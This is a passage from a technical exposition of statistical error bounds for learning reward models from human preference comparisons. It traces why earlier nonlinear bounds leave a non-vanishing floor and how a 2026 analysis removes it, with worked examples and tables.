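$$C\,B\,\sqrt{\frac{b_2}{\gamma} + b_1b_2B}.$$

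The reward class and the ball determine the constants $b_1$, $b_2$ and $\gamma$, whereas $\lambda$ can be chosen freely. Zhu and colleagues point out that the dependence on the Hessian does not vanish as $n\to\infty$, and they leave open how to get a vanishing rate when $b_2 > 0$. They also say that a similar argument works for rankings of several items and for trajectories. If so, those bounds would also have a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

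Chen and colleagues summarise the leftover term as a constant times $b_2$, but in the theorem it grows with the square root of $b_2$. This is worse for nearly linear rewards, because making the reward a hundred times less curved shrinks the term only by a factor of about ten.

### Tracing the two leftover terms

The difficulty comes entirely from the curvature, because the earlier argument still bounds the noise. The gradient of the loss at $\theta^*$ is still a sum of mean-zero residuals, now multiplied by $\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)$ instead of $x_i$, and its norm shrinks at the same rate as before.

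Take the residual-weighted Hessian first. A residual is at most 1 in absolute value. The Hessian of $\eta$ is the difference of two reward Hessians, so its norm is at most $2b_2$. Multiplying these worst cases gives

$$\nabla^2L(\theta) \;\succeq\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\eta_i(\theta)\nabla\eta_i(\theta)^\top - 2b_2 I,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the left side has at least as much curvature as the right side in every direction. For the curvature to come anywhere near this limit, the model would have to be confidently wrong about almost every comparison, and wrong in a way that lined up with the sign of every Hessian. At $\theta^*$ the residuals average out to zero, a fact that the proof uses for the gradient but not here.

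The outer products on the right are still at $\theta$, while $\Sigma$ uses gradients at $\theta^*$. To switch between them, write $\nabla\eta_i(\theta) = \nabla\eta_i(\theta^*) + u_i$. The bound on the Hessian limits the drift $u_i$ to $2b_2\|\theta-\theta^*\|$. Expanding the outer product gives the one at $\theta^*$, two cross terms, and $u_iu_i^\top$, which is never negative, so the proof can discard it. The cross terms can be negative, and the proof again assumes the worst, so that the drift is as large as possible and points against the gradient. The result is

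$$v^\top\nabla^2L(\theta)\,v \;\ge\; \gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2 - q\|v\|^2, \qquad q = 2b_2(1 + 2\gamma b_1B).$$

(The drift part of $q$ ought to be four times larger. The printed proof takes $b_1$ as the limit on $\|\nabla\eta\|$ and $B$ as the limit on $\|\theta-\theta^*\|$, and both should be doubled. The unspecified $C$ absorbs the difference.)

From here the argument runs as in the linear case. The fitted parameters have a loss no higher than that of $\theta^*$, so

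$$\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} + q\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The extra term $q\|\Delta\|^2$ shrinks with $\Delta$ until the proof makes it a constant by replacing $\|\Delta\|^2$ with $4B^2$, its largest possible value inside the ball. Dividing by $\gamma$ then gives $8b_2B^2/\gamma + 16b_1b_2B^3$. The first term comes from the worst case for the residuals, and the second from the drift of the gradients. The drift term has no $1/\gamma$ because drift affects only the outer products, which $\gamma$ already multiplies. Because $\gamma$ falls exponentially in $b_0$, the residual term is usually much larger.

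That last replacement isn't always necessary. If the smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of $\Sigma$ is positive, then $\|\Delta\|^2 \le \|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2/\alpha$. If also $q < \gamma\alpha$, the extra term can move to the left side of the inequality, which (with $\lambda = 0$) gives

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{\gamma - q/\alpha}.$$

This bound shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows, but it requires $b_2 < \gamma\alpha/2$. Few rewards meet that condition unless they are very nearly linear.

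### A reward with one parameter

A small example that can be solved by hand shows how loose the theorem's bound can be. Suppose people compare the same two items $n$ times. One item has reward $\theta + k\theta^2/2$ and the other has reward 0, with $k = 0.5$, $\theta^* = 0.5$ and $B = 1$.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the reward is at most 1.25 in absolute value, its slope is at most 1.5, and its second derivative is always 0.5. So $b_0 = 1.25$, $b_1 = 1.5$, $b_2 = 0.5$, and $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-2.5}+e^{2.5}) \approx 0.070$. The two leftover terms are $b_2/\gamma \approx 7.13$ and $b_1b_2B = 0.75$, so the floor is $C\sqrt{7.88} \approx 2.81\,C$.

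The slope of $\eta$ at $\theta^*$ is 1.25, so $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma = 1.25\,|\Delta|$. The point of the interval furthest from 0.5 is −1, at a distance of 1.5, so the error in this norm can never exceed 1.875. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $2.82\,C$ at ten thousand comparisons and $2.81\,C$ at a million. Even with $C = 1$, the bound is larger than the maximum possible error, and with the constants given in the proof, its floor is about 8.3.

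Even with a better $\gamma$, the floor stays just above 1.875 when $C = 1$. Because the other item's reward is fixed at 0, $\eta$ stays between −0.75 and 1.25, where the logistic slope is at least 0.173. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.173 instead of 0.070 lowers the floor only to $1.91\,C$.

The estimator itself does very well. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons that the first item won. The fitted reward difference is again $\hat\eta = \log(w/(1-w))$, and solving $\hat\theta + \hat\theta^2/4 = \hat\eta$ gives

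$$\hat\theta = 2\big(\sqrt{1+\hat\eta}-1\big).$$

At $\theta^*$, the reward difference is 0.5625, the true win probability is 0.637, and the logistic slope is 0.231. The standard deviation of $\hat\eta$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt{0.231\,n} = 2.08/\sqrt n$, which to first order is also the typical size of $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. At $n = 10{,}000$ it is 0.021. The first item should win about 6,370 of the 10,000 comparisons. If it wins 6,418, one standard deviation more, then $\hat\theta = 0.516$ and $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma = 0.021$.

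The loss in this example is non-convex. With unlimited data, its second derivative is 0.36 at $\theta^*$, drops below zero at about $\theta = -0.54$, and reaches −0.10 at $\theta = -1$. But the proof's lower bound on the second derivative is −1.10 everywhere in the interval, including at $\theta^*$. With ten thousand comparisons, the residual-weighted Hessian at $\theta^*$ is typically about 0.0024 in size, while the proof's bound on it is $2b_2 = 1$.

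The downward bend also does no harm here, because the loss still has a single minimum. Its first derivative is $(\sigma(\eta)-w)(1+\theta/2)$. The second factor is positive throughout the interval and $\eta$ rises with $\theta$, so the derivative changes sign exactly once. The estimator is therefore sound for this reward, even though the bound is loose.

### A minimiser need not be the only one

Zhu and colleagues give a more general reason to expect that maximum likelihood works for nonlinear rewards. They replace the observed outcomes by their true probabilities, which is what unlimited data would amount to. For one pair with true win probability $p^*$ and predicted probability $p_\theta$, the expected loss is then

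$$H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is and doesn't depend on $\theta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. It is never negative and is zero when the two probabilities agree. At $\theta^*$ they agree for every pair, so $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss over all $\theta$. The argument uses no derivatives and works for any reward function as long as realizability holds.

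*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a finite-sample counterpart, a bound on the expected loss of the fitted model for a general parametrised reward. For parametric models with bounded norm, that loss converges to the lowest possible one as $n$ grows. By the decomposition above, the average KL divergence then converges to zero, so the predicted win probabilities become correct on the kind of pairs people compared. A lemma in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) bounds the errors in the reward differences directly. For a finite class of $N$ bounded rewards, the sum of the squared errors over the data is at most a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$. The average squared error therefore falls like $1/n$, with no Hessian in the bound.

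None of this shows that $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$. Every $\theta$ that predicts the same win probabilities as $\theta^*$ on the compared pairs has the same expected loss, so $\theta^*$ is a minimiser but may not be the only one. Raising $k$ to 5 in the one-parameter example produces a second. The reward is then $\theta + 2.5\theta^2$, which equals 1.125 at both $\theta^* = 0.5$ and $\theta = -0.9$, so the two values fit every possible set of outcomes equally well. Zhu and colleagues let the estimator return any minimiser, so it may return the one near −0.9, however many comparisons there are. The slope of $\eta$ at $\theta^*$ is 3.5, so the error is then about $3.5\times1.4 = 4.9$.

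| $k$ | Floor in Theorem A.2 | Largest error the interval allows | Actual error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $0.23\,C$ | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $2.8\,C$ | 1.88 | 0 |
| 2 | $10.9\,C$ | 3.00 | 0 at the global minimum, 3.00 at a local one |
| 5 | $74\,C$ | 5.25 | 0 or 4.9 |

At $k = 0.005$ the floor is useful if $C$ is below about 6. At $k = 2$ the expected loss has only one global minimum, but the reward has a turning point at $\theta = -0.5$. Gradient descent from any starting point below $-0.5$ moves to the edge at $\theta = -1$ and stays there, with a loss 0.066 above the global minimum.

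The case $k = 5$ satisfies realizability and Assumption A.1, yet the error need not shrink. So no proof that relies on those assumptions alone can remove the floor for every nonlinear reward, and a proof that does remove it must add a condition that excludes cases like this one. Requiring good coverage at $\theta^*$ would not be enough, since $\alpha$ is $3.5^2 = 12.25$ here, well away from zero. Chen and colleagues describe the 2023 result as meaning that the learning error need not converge to zero even with infinite data. The claim is true of nonlinear rewards in general, but an upper bound with a floor doesn't establish it, and it is false at $k = 0.5$.

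Which pairs people compare also matters. If some comparisons involved a third item with reward $\theta$, they would quickly distinguish 0.5 from −0.9. Extra comparisons help less with neural networks, because some ambiguities come from the architecture. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same reward function. Unless the parameter class excludes such copies, a bound on the distance to one particular $\theta^*$ has to allow for the estimator returning a different copy.

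### Later analyses with the same floor

The floor reappears in work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer minus the log-probability given by a reference policy, the model from which training started. A constant $\beta$ scales the difference between two implicit rewards before it enters the logistic function.

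Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study what happens when some of the labels are wrong. Each comparison is reversed with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, and they design a loss that corrects for this on average. For policies whose implicit reward is linear in the parameters, the estimation error falls like $\sqrt{d/n}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For neural policies they make the same three assumptions as Zhu and colleagues, this time about the network output from which the policy computes its probabilities. Their Theorem 4.2 then has the floor

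$$C'B\sqrt{\frac{b_2}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)} + b_1b_2B}.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues take the same steps in their proof. They replace each residual by its worst case, bound the drift of the gradients using $b_2$, and replace $\|\Delta\|^2$ by a multiple of $B^2$. They state that the error will not vanish for neural policies, by which they mean their bound on the error.

Label noise raises this floor. In the corrected loss, wrong labels multiply the outer-product part of the Hessian by $1-2\varepsilon$, but they don't change the worst case for the residual-weighted Hessian. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the first term under the root is five times as large as with clean labels. Extra comparisons can offset the noise in the part of the bound that shrinks, but not in the floor.

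Tuning $\beta$ doesn't remove this term either. The reference policy's outputs also enter the reward difference, which doubles its range, so here $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-4\beta b_0}+e^{4\beta b_0})$. A large $\beta$ makes $\gamma$ tiny, while a small $\beta$ makes $1/\beta$ large. With $b_0 = 1.25$, $b_2 = 0.5$ and clean labels, the first term is smallest at $\beta \approx 0.31$, where it equals 11.2, compared with 7.1 for the reward model with the same constants.

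The experiments in the same paper use neural policies, for which the theorem gives only a very weak guarantee. Chowdhury and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons, reversed each label with probability 0.4, and used them to train GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps the corrected method reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88. This doesn't test the theorem, because the experiment measures the reward of the generated text and not the distance to any $\theta^*$. The theorem also couldn't have predicted the result, because even without the floor, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 278 at this size.

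*SquareχPO* (2025), a method for preference labels that are corrupted or randomised for privacy, instead bounds how much reward the trained policy loses relative to the best one. It reports a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ under general function approximation, compared with $1/n^{1/4}$ for Chowdhury and colleagues. Their rate is slower because their policy theorem requires a $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ (ignoring logarithms), and the error depends on $\sqrt\lambda$. The same rate already appears for log-linear policies, so the Hessian does not cause it.

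A floor can also come from errors in the learner's model of its environment, rather than from the reward's curvature. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learner that can't observe the true state of its environment, such as what a user wants. It infers a belief, a probability for each possible state, from noisy observations and a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. The reward of a belief is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. This average is linear in those rewards, so it adds no Hessian term. But if the learned model is slightly wrong, the beliefs are wrong too, and so are the features on which the learner fits the reward.

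The bound separates an error that goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows from one that depends on the accuracy of the learned environment model. The expected error in the beliefs provably stays bounded over time if the influence of past states fades quickly enough, but it does not go to zero while the model stays fixed. Unlike the floor at $k = 0.5$, this one probably reflects a real error in many cases, because the estimator's features are systematically wrong. More trajectories would reduce it by improving the environment model, whereas more comparisons would not.

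## How the 2026 analysis removes the floor

The older nonlinear bound has a floor because its proof allows the residual-weighted Hessian to be as large as $2b_2$ everywhere. At the true parameters it is usually far smaller. The residuals there have mean zero, so the average shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Chen and colleagues build their Theorem 1 on this fact. They show that the downward curvature between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ is at most the sum of a term that shrinks with $n$ and a term proportional to the distance between the two points, and neither term leaves a floor. (The PDF carries the date March 2025, but the journal's entry for Chen and colleagues gives 2026.)

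### Two more limits on the reward

Theorem 1 keeps the limits $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the reward, its gradient and its Hessian, and adds two more. Each entry of the reward's Hessian is at most $c_1$ in absolute value, and the gradient of each entry with respect to $\theta$ has length at most $c_2$. The toy reward $\theta_1\theta_2$ has a constant Hessian with entries 0 and 1, so $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$. The reward $\theta^3$ has second derivative $6\theta$, so $c_1 = 6B$ and $c_2 = 6$. For a linear reward, both constants are zero.

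The constant $c_1$ overlaps with $b_2$. No entry of a matrix exceeds its norm, and the norm of a $d\times d$ matrix is at most $d$ times its largest entry, so the smallest valid $c_1$ lies between $b_2/d$ and $b_2$. The constant $c_2$ is new because it bounds third derivatives, which don't appear in the older theorem.

The theorem assumes less about the labels than the Bradley-Terry model does. The label $p_i$ may be any number between 0 and 1, as long as its mean is $\sigma(\eta_i(\theta^*))$, so an annotator who barely prefers the first item could report 0.6 instead of 1. The proof requires the residuals at $\theta^*$ to be independent, bounded and mean-zero, and graded labels can meet all three conditions.

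### The residuals average out only at the true parameters

Write $R(\theta)$ for the residual-weighted Hessian,

$$R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\sigma(\eta_i(\theta)) - p_i\big)\,\nabla^2\eta_i(\theta).$$

Once the compared pairs are fixed, the Hessians $\nabla^2\eta_i(\theta^*)$ are fixed too, and only people's answers are random. So $R(\theta^*)$ is an average of $n$ independent mean-zero matrices. The zero mean depends on realizability, as in the linear proof.

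However, the Taylor step needs the curvature at some point $\theta'$ on the line between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, where the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. In the one-parameter example, people compare an item with reward $\theta + \theta^2/4$ with an item whose reward is 0, and $\theta^* = 0.5$. With unlimited data, $R$ is zero at $\theta = 0.5$, but it is $-0.014$ at $\theta = 0.4$ and $-0.158$ at $\theta = -1$, so collecting more comparisons doesn't make it vanish at those two points.

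The point $\theta'$ also depends on the answers, because $\hat\theta$ does. The Hessians at $\theta'$ therefore depend on the same answers they multiply, so the terms of $R(\theta')$ are not independent and the standard inequalities for averages don't apply to them.

Chen and colleagues get round both problems by splitting each entry of the matrix in two:

$$R_{jk}(\theta') = R_{jk}(\theta^*) + \big[R_{jk}(\theta') - R_{jk}(\theta^*)\big].$$

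The 2026 analysis bounds the first part with a probabilistic argument at the one point where the residuals have mean zero. For the bracket, it uses calculus to derive an inequality that holds for every point in the ball and every possible set of answers, so the bound holds however $\theta'$ depends on the answers.

### Averaging at the true parameters

An entry of $\nabla^2\eta_i$ is the difference of two reward Hessian entries, so it is at most $2c_1$ in absolute value. A residual is at most 1. Each comparison therefore contributes to $R_{jk}(\theta^*)$ a number between $-2c_1$ and $2c_1$ with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such independent bounded numbers strays from its mean:

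$$P\big(|R_{jk}(\theta^*)| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n t^2}{8c_1^2}\Big).$$

Setting the right side to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that one particular entry is at most $c_1\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, and all of them have to be small at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one entry fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so it is enough to allow each entry a failure probability of $\delta/d^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry then satisfies

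$$|R_{jk}(\theta^*)| \;\le\; c_1\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2d^2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Controlling all the entries together makes the limit only a little larger, because $d^2$ appears inside a logarithm. The reward network in the HalfCheetah experiment has 84 parameters, so its Hessian has 7,056 entries. At $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is $5.4\,c_1/\sqrt n$ for a single entry and $10.0\,c_1/\sqrt n$ for all 7,056 together.

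### Moving away from the true parameters

The bracket in the split measures how much an entry of $R$ changes between $\theta^*$ and $\theta'$. Each comparison's contribution is a product of a residual and a Hessian entry, and moving $\theta$ changes both factors. By the product rule, its gradient in $\theta$ is

$$\sigma'(\eta_i)\,\nabla\eta_i\,\frac{\partial^2\eta_i}{\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k} \;+\; \big(\sigma(\eta_i)-p_i\big)\,\nabla\frac{\partial^2\eta_i}{\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k}.$$

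In the first term the prediction changes. The logistic slope is at most ¼, the gradient of $\eta_i$ at most $2b_1$ and the Hessian entry at most $2c_1$, which multiply to $b_1c_1$. In the second term the Hessian entry itself changes, by at most $2c_2$ per unit of distance, and the residual is at most 1. By the mean value theorem,

$$|R_{jk}(\theta') - R_{jk}(\theta^*)| \;\le\; (b_1c_1 + 2c_2)\,\|\theta'-\theta^*\|.$$

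In the one-parameter example, $b_1 = 1.5$, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 0$, so the change is at most 0.75 times the distance. At $\theta = 0.4$ the limit is 0.075, about five times the actual change of 0.014. Unlike the older limit of $2b_2$, this limit goes to zero as $\theta'$ approaches $\theta^*$.

### From entries to the whole matrix

The curvature along a direction depends on the matrix as a whole, so the proof needs a bound on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Chen and colleagues use the elementary fact that a $d\times d$ matrix whose entries are all at most $e$ has spectral norm at most $de$. Together with the two bounds on the entries, this gives

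$$\|R(\theta')\| \;\le\; h_n + d\,(b_1c_1+2c_2)\,\|\theta'-\theta^*\|, \qquad h_n = d\,c_1\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2d^2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor $d$ loosens the bound the most, but it is needed only if nearly all the entries are close to their limit and their signs line up. For example, a reward with 84 parameters might add up 42 products, $x_1\theta_1\theta_2 + x_2\theta_3\theta_4 + \dots$, where the features $x_j$ lie between −1 and 1. Each row of its Hessian has at most one nonzero entry, so the norm of $R$ equals its largest entry, which is at most about $10/\sqrt n$ with 95% confidence. The bound $h_n$ is 84 times larger, or $842/\sqrt n$.

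For this reward, $b_2 = c_1 = 1$, so the older worst case is 2. The new bound on $R(\theta^*)$ falls below 2 only after about 177,000 comparisons. Without the factor $d$, about 25 would be enough. Concentration inequalities for whole matrices avoid most of this loss.

### The drift of the gradients

The analysis also has to relate the outer-product part of the loss's Hessian at $\theta'$ to its value at $\theta^*$, because $\Sigma$ uses the gradients at $\theta^*$. For this step, Chen and colleagues follow the proof by Zhu and colleagues almost line by line. With the correct bound of $2b_1$ on the gradient of $\eta_i$, the two cross terms in that proof lower the curvature by at most $8\gamma b_1b_2\|\theta'-\theta^*\|$.

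At this point, the older proof replaces the distance with a multiple of the radius $B$. Chen and colleagues keep the distance, which makes the drift harmless near $\theta^*$ without any averaging or assumption about third derivatives.

Since $\theta'$ lies between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, its distance from $\theta^*$ is at most $\|\Delta\|$. Adding up the pieces gives, for any direction $v$,

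$$v^\top\nabla^2L(\theta')\,v \;\ge\; \gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2 - \big(h_n + \kappa\|\Delta\|\big)\|v\|^2, \qquad \kappa = 8\gamma b_1b_2 + d\,(b_1c_1+2c_2).$$

The older proof has the same inequality with the constant $q = 2b_2(1+2\gamma b_1B)$ in place of $h_n + \kappa\|\Delta\|$. With $v = \Delta$, the old penalty $q\|\Delta\|^2$ is quadratic in the error, and so is the curvature term $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ that must outweigh it. If $q$ is too large, the penalty exceeds the curvature term however small the error is. The new penalty has a quadratic part, whose coefficient $h_n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, and a cubic part $\kappa\|\Delta\|^3$, which is negligible next to the curvature term when the error is small. So the curvature term exceeds the new penalty for large $n$ and small errors, provided the smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of $\Sigma$ is positive.

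### The quadratic inequality

The rest of the proof resembles the linear case. The loss at $\hat\theta$ is no higher than at $\theta^*$, so the curvature term can't exceed the product of the gradient's norm at $\theta^*$ and the error's norm by more than the penalties allow. The inequality of Hsu and colleagues bounds the gradient's norm exactly as before. Chen and colleagues write this bound as

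$$a_0 = \sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Let $x$ be the error norm $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$. The penalties involve the Euclidean length of $\Delta$, which is at most $x/\sqrt{\lambda+\alpha}$, because $\lambda+\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma+\lambda I$. Substituting this and dividing by $x$ leaves

$$a_1x - a_2x^2 \;\le\; a_0, \qquad a_1 = \frac{\gamma\alpha - h_n}{\lambda+\alpha}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{\kappa}{(\lambda+\alpha)^{3/2}}.$$

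Chen and colleagues give $a_1$ in a longer form that simplifies to this one. The constant $a_0$ measures the noise, and $a_1$ measures the curvature at $\theta^*$ minus the allowance for $R(\theta^*)$. $a_2$ measures how fast the guaranteed curvature falls as the error grows. For a linear reward, $h_n$ and $\kappa$ are zero, and the inequality reduces to $x \le a_0/a_1$.

For a nonlinear reward, the inequality requires $a_1x - a_2x^2$ to be at most $a_0$ when $x$ is the actual error. Plotted against $x$, this expression is a curve that rises from zero to a peak of $a_1^2/(4a_2)$, then falls back to zero at $x = a_1/a_2$. While $n$ is small, $a_0$ is above the peak, and the inequality excludes no errors. As $n$ grows, $a_0$ drops below the peak, and the inequality excludes errors near the peak. The error must then lie either between zero and the point where the curve first reaches $a_0$, or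 at or beyond the point where it falls back to $a_0$.

The lower range ends at

$$x_- = \frac{a_1-\sqrt{a_1^2-4a_0a_2}}{2a_2} = \frac{2a_0}{a_1+\sqrt{a_1^2-4a_0a_2}}.$$

Theorem 1 states the bound in the first form, but the second is easier to read. The square root lies between 0 and $a_1$, so $x_-$ is between $a_0/a_1$ and $2a_0/a_1$, and it approaches $a_0/a_1$ as $a_0$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0$, $a_1$ approaches $\gamma$. The bound therefore behaves like $a_0/\gamma$, the bound for a linear reward, plus a correction of order $1/n$ due to nonlinearity. For large $n$, the second derivatives affect only this correction, which shrinks faster than $a_0/\gamma$.

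### What the two ranges look like

Chen and colleagues take $\gamma$ to be the smallest logistic slope that actually occurs, which is 0.173 in the one-parameter example. The slope of $\eta$ at $\theta^*$ is 1.25, so $\alpha = 1.56$, and the formulas give $\kappa = 1.79$ and $a_2 = 0.92$. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the inequality excludes nothing until there are about 200,000 comparisons.

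| Comparisons | Lower range | Upper range | Linear-style bound $a_0/\gamma$ | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | everything allowed | everything allowed | 0.064 | 0.0066 |
| 1 million | up to 0.0233 | from 0.164 | 0.0202 | 0.0021 |
| 100 million | up to 0.00204 | from 0.187 | 0.00202 | 0.00021 |

The lower range ends 15% above the linear-style bound at a million comparisons and about 1% above it at 100 million. The upper range starts near $a_1/a_2 = 0.189$ however much data there is. The interval allows errors of up to 1.875 in this norm, so most of the interval lies in the upper range.

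The inequality doesn't determine which range contains $\hat\theta$. Theorem 1 settles this by requiring a small enough ball, and a radius of 1 is too large here. The estimator is in the lower range in this example, but only because its loss has a single minimum, a fact the theorem doesn't use.

For the reward with $k = 5$, which is $\theta + 2.5\theta^2$, the second minimiser is near −0.9 and has an error of about 4.9. The upper range contains this error for every $n$ large enough to separate the ranges, so loose constants alone don't explain the upper range. A tighter value of $a_2$ could move the start of the upper range outwards, but never past 4.9.

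### A missing factor of one half

Chen and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, leave out the factor ½ in the Taylor remainder, but Theorem 1 has no unspecified constant to absorb it. Restoring the factor changes the right side of the quadratic inequality to $2a_0$, which doubles the leading constant but keeps the rate at $1/\sqrt n$. In the one-parameter example, the number of comparisons at which the two ranges separate rises from about 200,000 to about 765,000.

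The theorem still holds as printed, because the proof's bound on the gradient is loose by the same factor. Like Zhu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues use a noise scale of 1 in that bound. A scale of ½ is enough, because each residual lies in an interval of length 1 even when labels are graded. Using ½ halves the bound and turns $2a_0$ back into $a_0$.

A second slip is offset in a similar way. The proof combines two events, one for the gradient and one for the entries of $R(\theta^*)$. The stated probability that both hold is at least $1-\delta$, but their failure probabilities, $\delta/2$ for the first and $\delta$ for the second, add up to $1.5\,\delta$. The logarithm in $h_n$ should therefore contain $4d^2/\delta$ instead of $2d^2/\delta$. The shorter interval for the residuals also halves the Hoeffding bound on each entry, which more than offsets the larger logarithm.

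A more careful Taylor step would improve the result. The proof evaluates the cubic penalty as if $\theta'$ were as far from $\theta^*$ as $\hat\theta$ is. In the integral form of the remainder, the points near $\theta^*$ have the most weight and the smallest penalty, so integrating along the line instead replaces $a_2$ with $a_2/3$. With the noise scale of ½, the ranges in the one-parameter example then separate at about 26,000 comparisons.

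### The simulation

Chen and colleagues support the averaging argument with a small simulation. There are four trajectories, which they encode as $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. For a trajectory $(s,t)$ the reward is

$$r_\theta = (\theta_1+\theta_1^3)\,s + (\theta_2+\theta_2^3)\,t + \theta_1\theta_2\,st,$$

with true parameters $(1, -1.1)$, so the four true rewards are 0, −2.43, 2 and −1.53. The cubes make the Hessian depend on $\theta$. For the third trajectory, for instance, the only non-zero entry is $6\theta_1$. The estimator can therefore change the Hessians that multiply the residuals, which is the dependence that the proof has to work around.

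The 2026 analysis plots the spectral norm of the residual-weighted Hessian, averaged over 100 runs, for $n$ from roughly 100 to 2,000 comparisons. The norm falls approximately as $1/\sqrt n$, so at least in this example, the dependence between the Hessians and the answers doesn't stop the residuals from averaging out.

The simulation takes the Hessians at $\hat\theta$, whereas the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality at $\theta^*$. The plotted values are around 0.01, but a direct calculation at $\theta^*$ for uniformly chosen pairs of different trajectories gives a typical norm of about $1.7/\sqrt n$, which is 0.17 at 100 comparisons and 0.038 at 2,000. The gap probably arises because the gradient of the loss is zero at $\hat\theta$ unless the estimate is on the edge of the ball. A zero gradient forces the fitted residuals to balance out in two directions, and the Hessians in this example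 lie largely along those directions. The plot therefore supports the rate but makes the matrix look smaller than it is at $\theta^*$.

The proof's bound is conservative in the same example. The smallest ball that contains the true parameters has radius 1.49, which makes $c_1$ about 8.9 and $b_2$ about 9.0.

| Comparisons | Typical norm of $R(\theta^*)$ | New bound $h_n$ ($\delta = 0.05$) | Older worst case $2b_2$ |
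|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 11 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 1.1 | 18 |
| 1 million | 0.0017 | 0.11 | 18 |

The new bound is nearly 70 times too large throughout, even with only two parameters, but it shrinks at the right rate.

### Comparison with the older bounds

Chen and colleagues claim a tighter bound than Zhu and colleagues for both linear and nonlinear rewards. For linear rewards, the claim depends on holding $\lambda$ at a fixed positive value. The older bound then keeps the term $\lambda B^2$ and levels off, while theirs goes to zero. But Zhu and colleagues allow $\lambda = 0$ whenever $\Sigma$ is invertible, which Theorem 1 requires anyway. At $\lambda = 0$, tracking the constants in the linear derivation gives the same $a_0/\gamma$ as Theorem 1, with a slightly smaller logarithm because the derivation doesn't have to control $R$.

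Even for someone who wants the error in a norm with fixed $\lambda$, the older result does better. The squared error in that norm is at most $1+\lambda/\alpha$ times the squared error in the $\Sigma$ norm, so the older bound at $\lambda = 0$ implies

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}}\;\frac{a_0}{\gamma}.$$

Theorem 1 has the factor $1+\lambda/\alpha$, while the older lemma has the square root of that factor. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 101 in Theorem 1 and about 10 in the older lemma. When $\alpha = 0$, the older lemma still bounds the error in the directions that the comparisons cover, but Theorem 1 gives no bound. The paper's contribution is therefore limited to nonlinear rewards.

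The new theorem does improve the bound for those rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that their bound must be smaller than the older one beyond some number of comparisons, because it goes to zero and the older one doesn't. This is correct whenever the new theorem's conditions hold, but they don't calculate how many comparisons are needed, and the theorem may give no bound for smaller $n$. The older theorem holds for every $n$ and every radius, so anyone applying the results could use whichever bound is smaller.

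The paper also compares Theorem 1 with a 2023 result by Zhan and co-workers, which bounds the policy's loss of reward using the complexity of the reward class and a coefficient for how well the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can compute this coefficient, because it depends on the unknown true reward and contains a supremum over all rewards in the class. Their Theorem 1 has a milder form of the same problem, since $\alpha$ depends on the unknown $\theta^*$. They address it with a second theorem that uses the gradients at $\hat\theta$.

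The assumptions of Theorem 1 limit the complexity of the reward class, although the paper also describes its result as free of such restrictions. With $d$ parameters in a ball of radius $B$ and gradients no longer than $b_1$, a finite set of about $(1+2Bb_1/\epsilon)^d$ rewards comes within $\epsilon$ of every reward in the class. The logarithm of that number is a standard measure of complexity, and it grows in proportion to $d$. No complexity measure appears by name in Theorem 1, but $d$ enters its bound directly through $a_0$, $h_n$ and $\kappa$.

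## What the repaired bound requires

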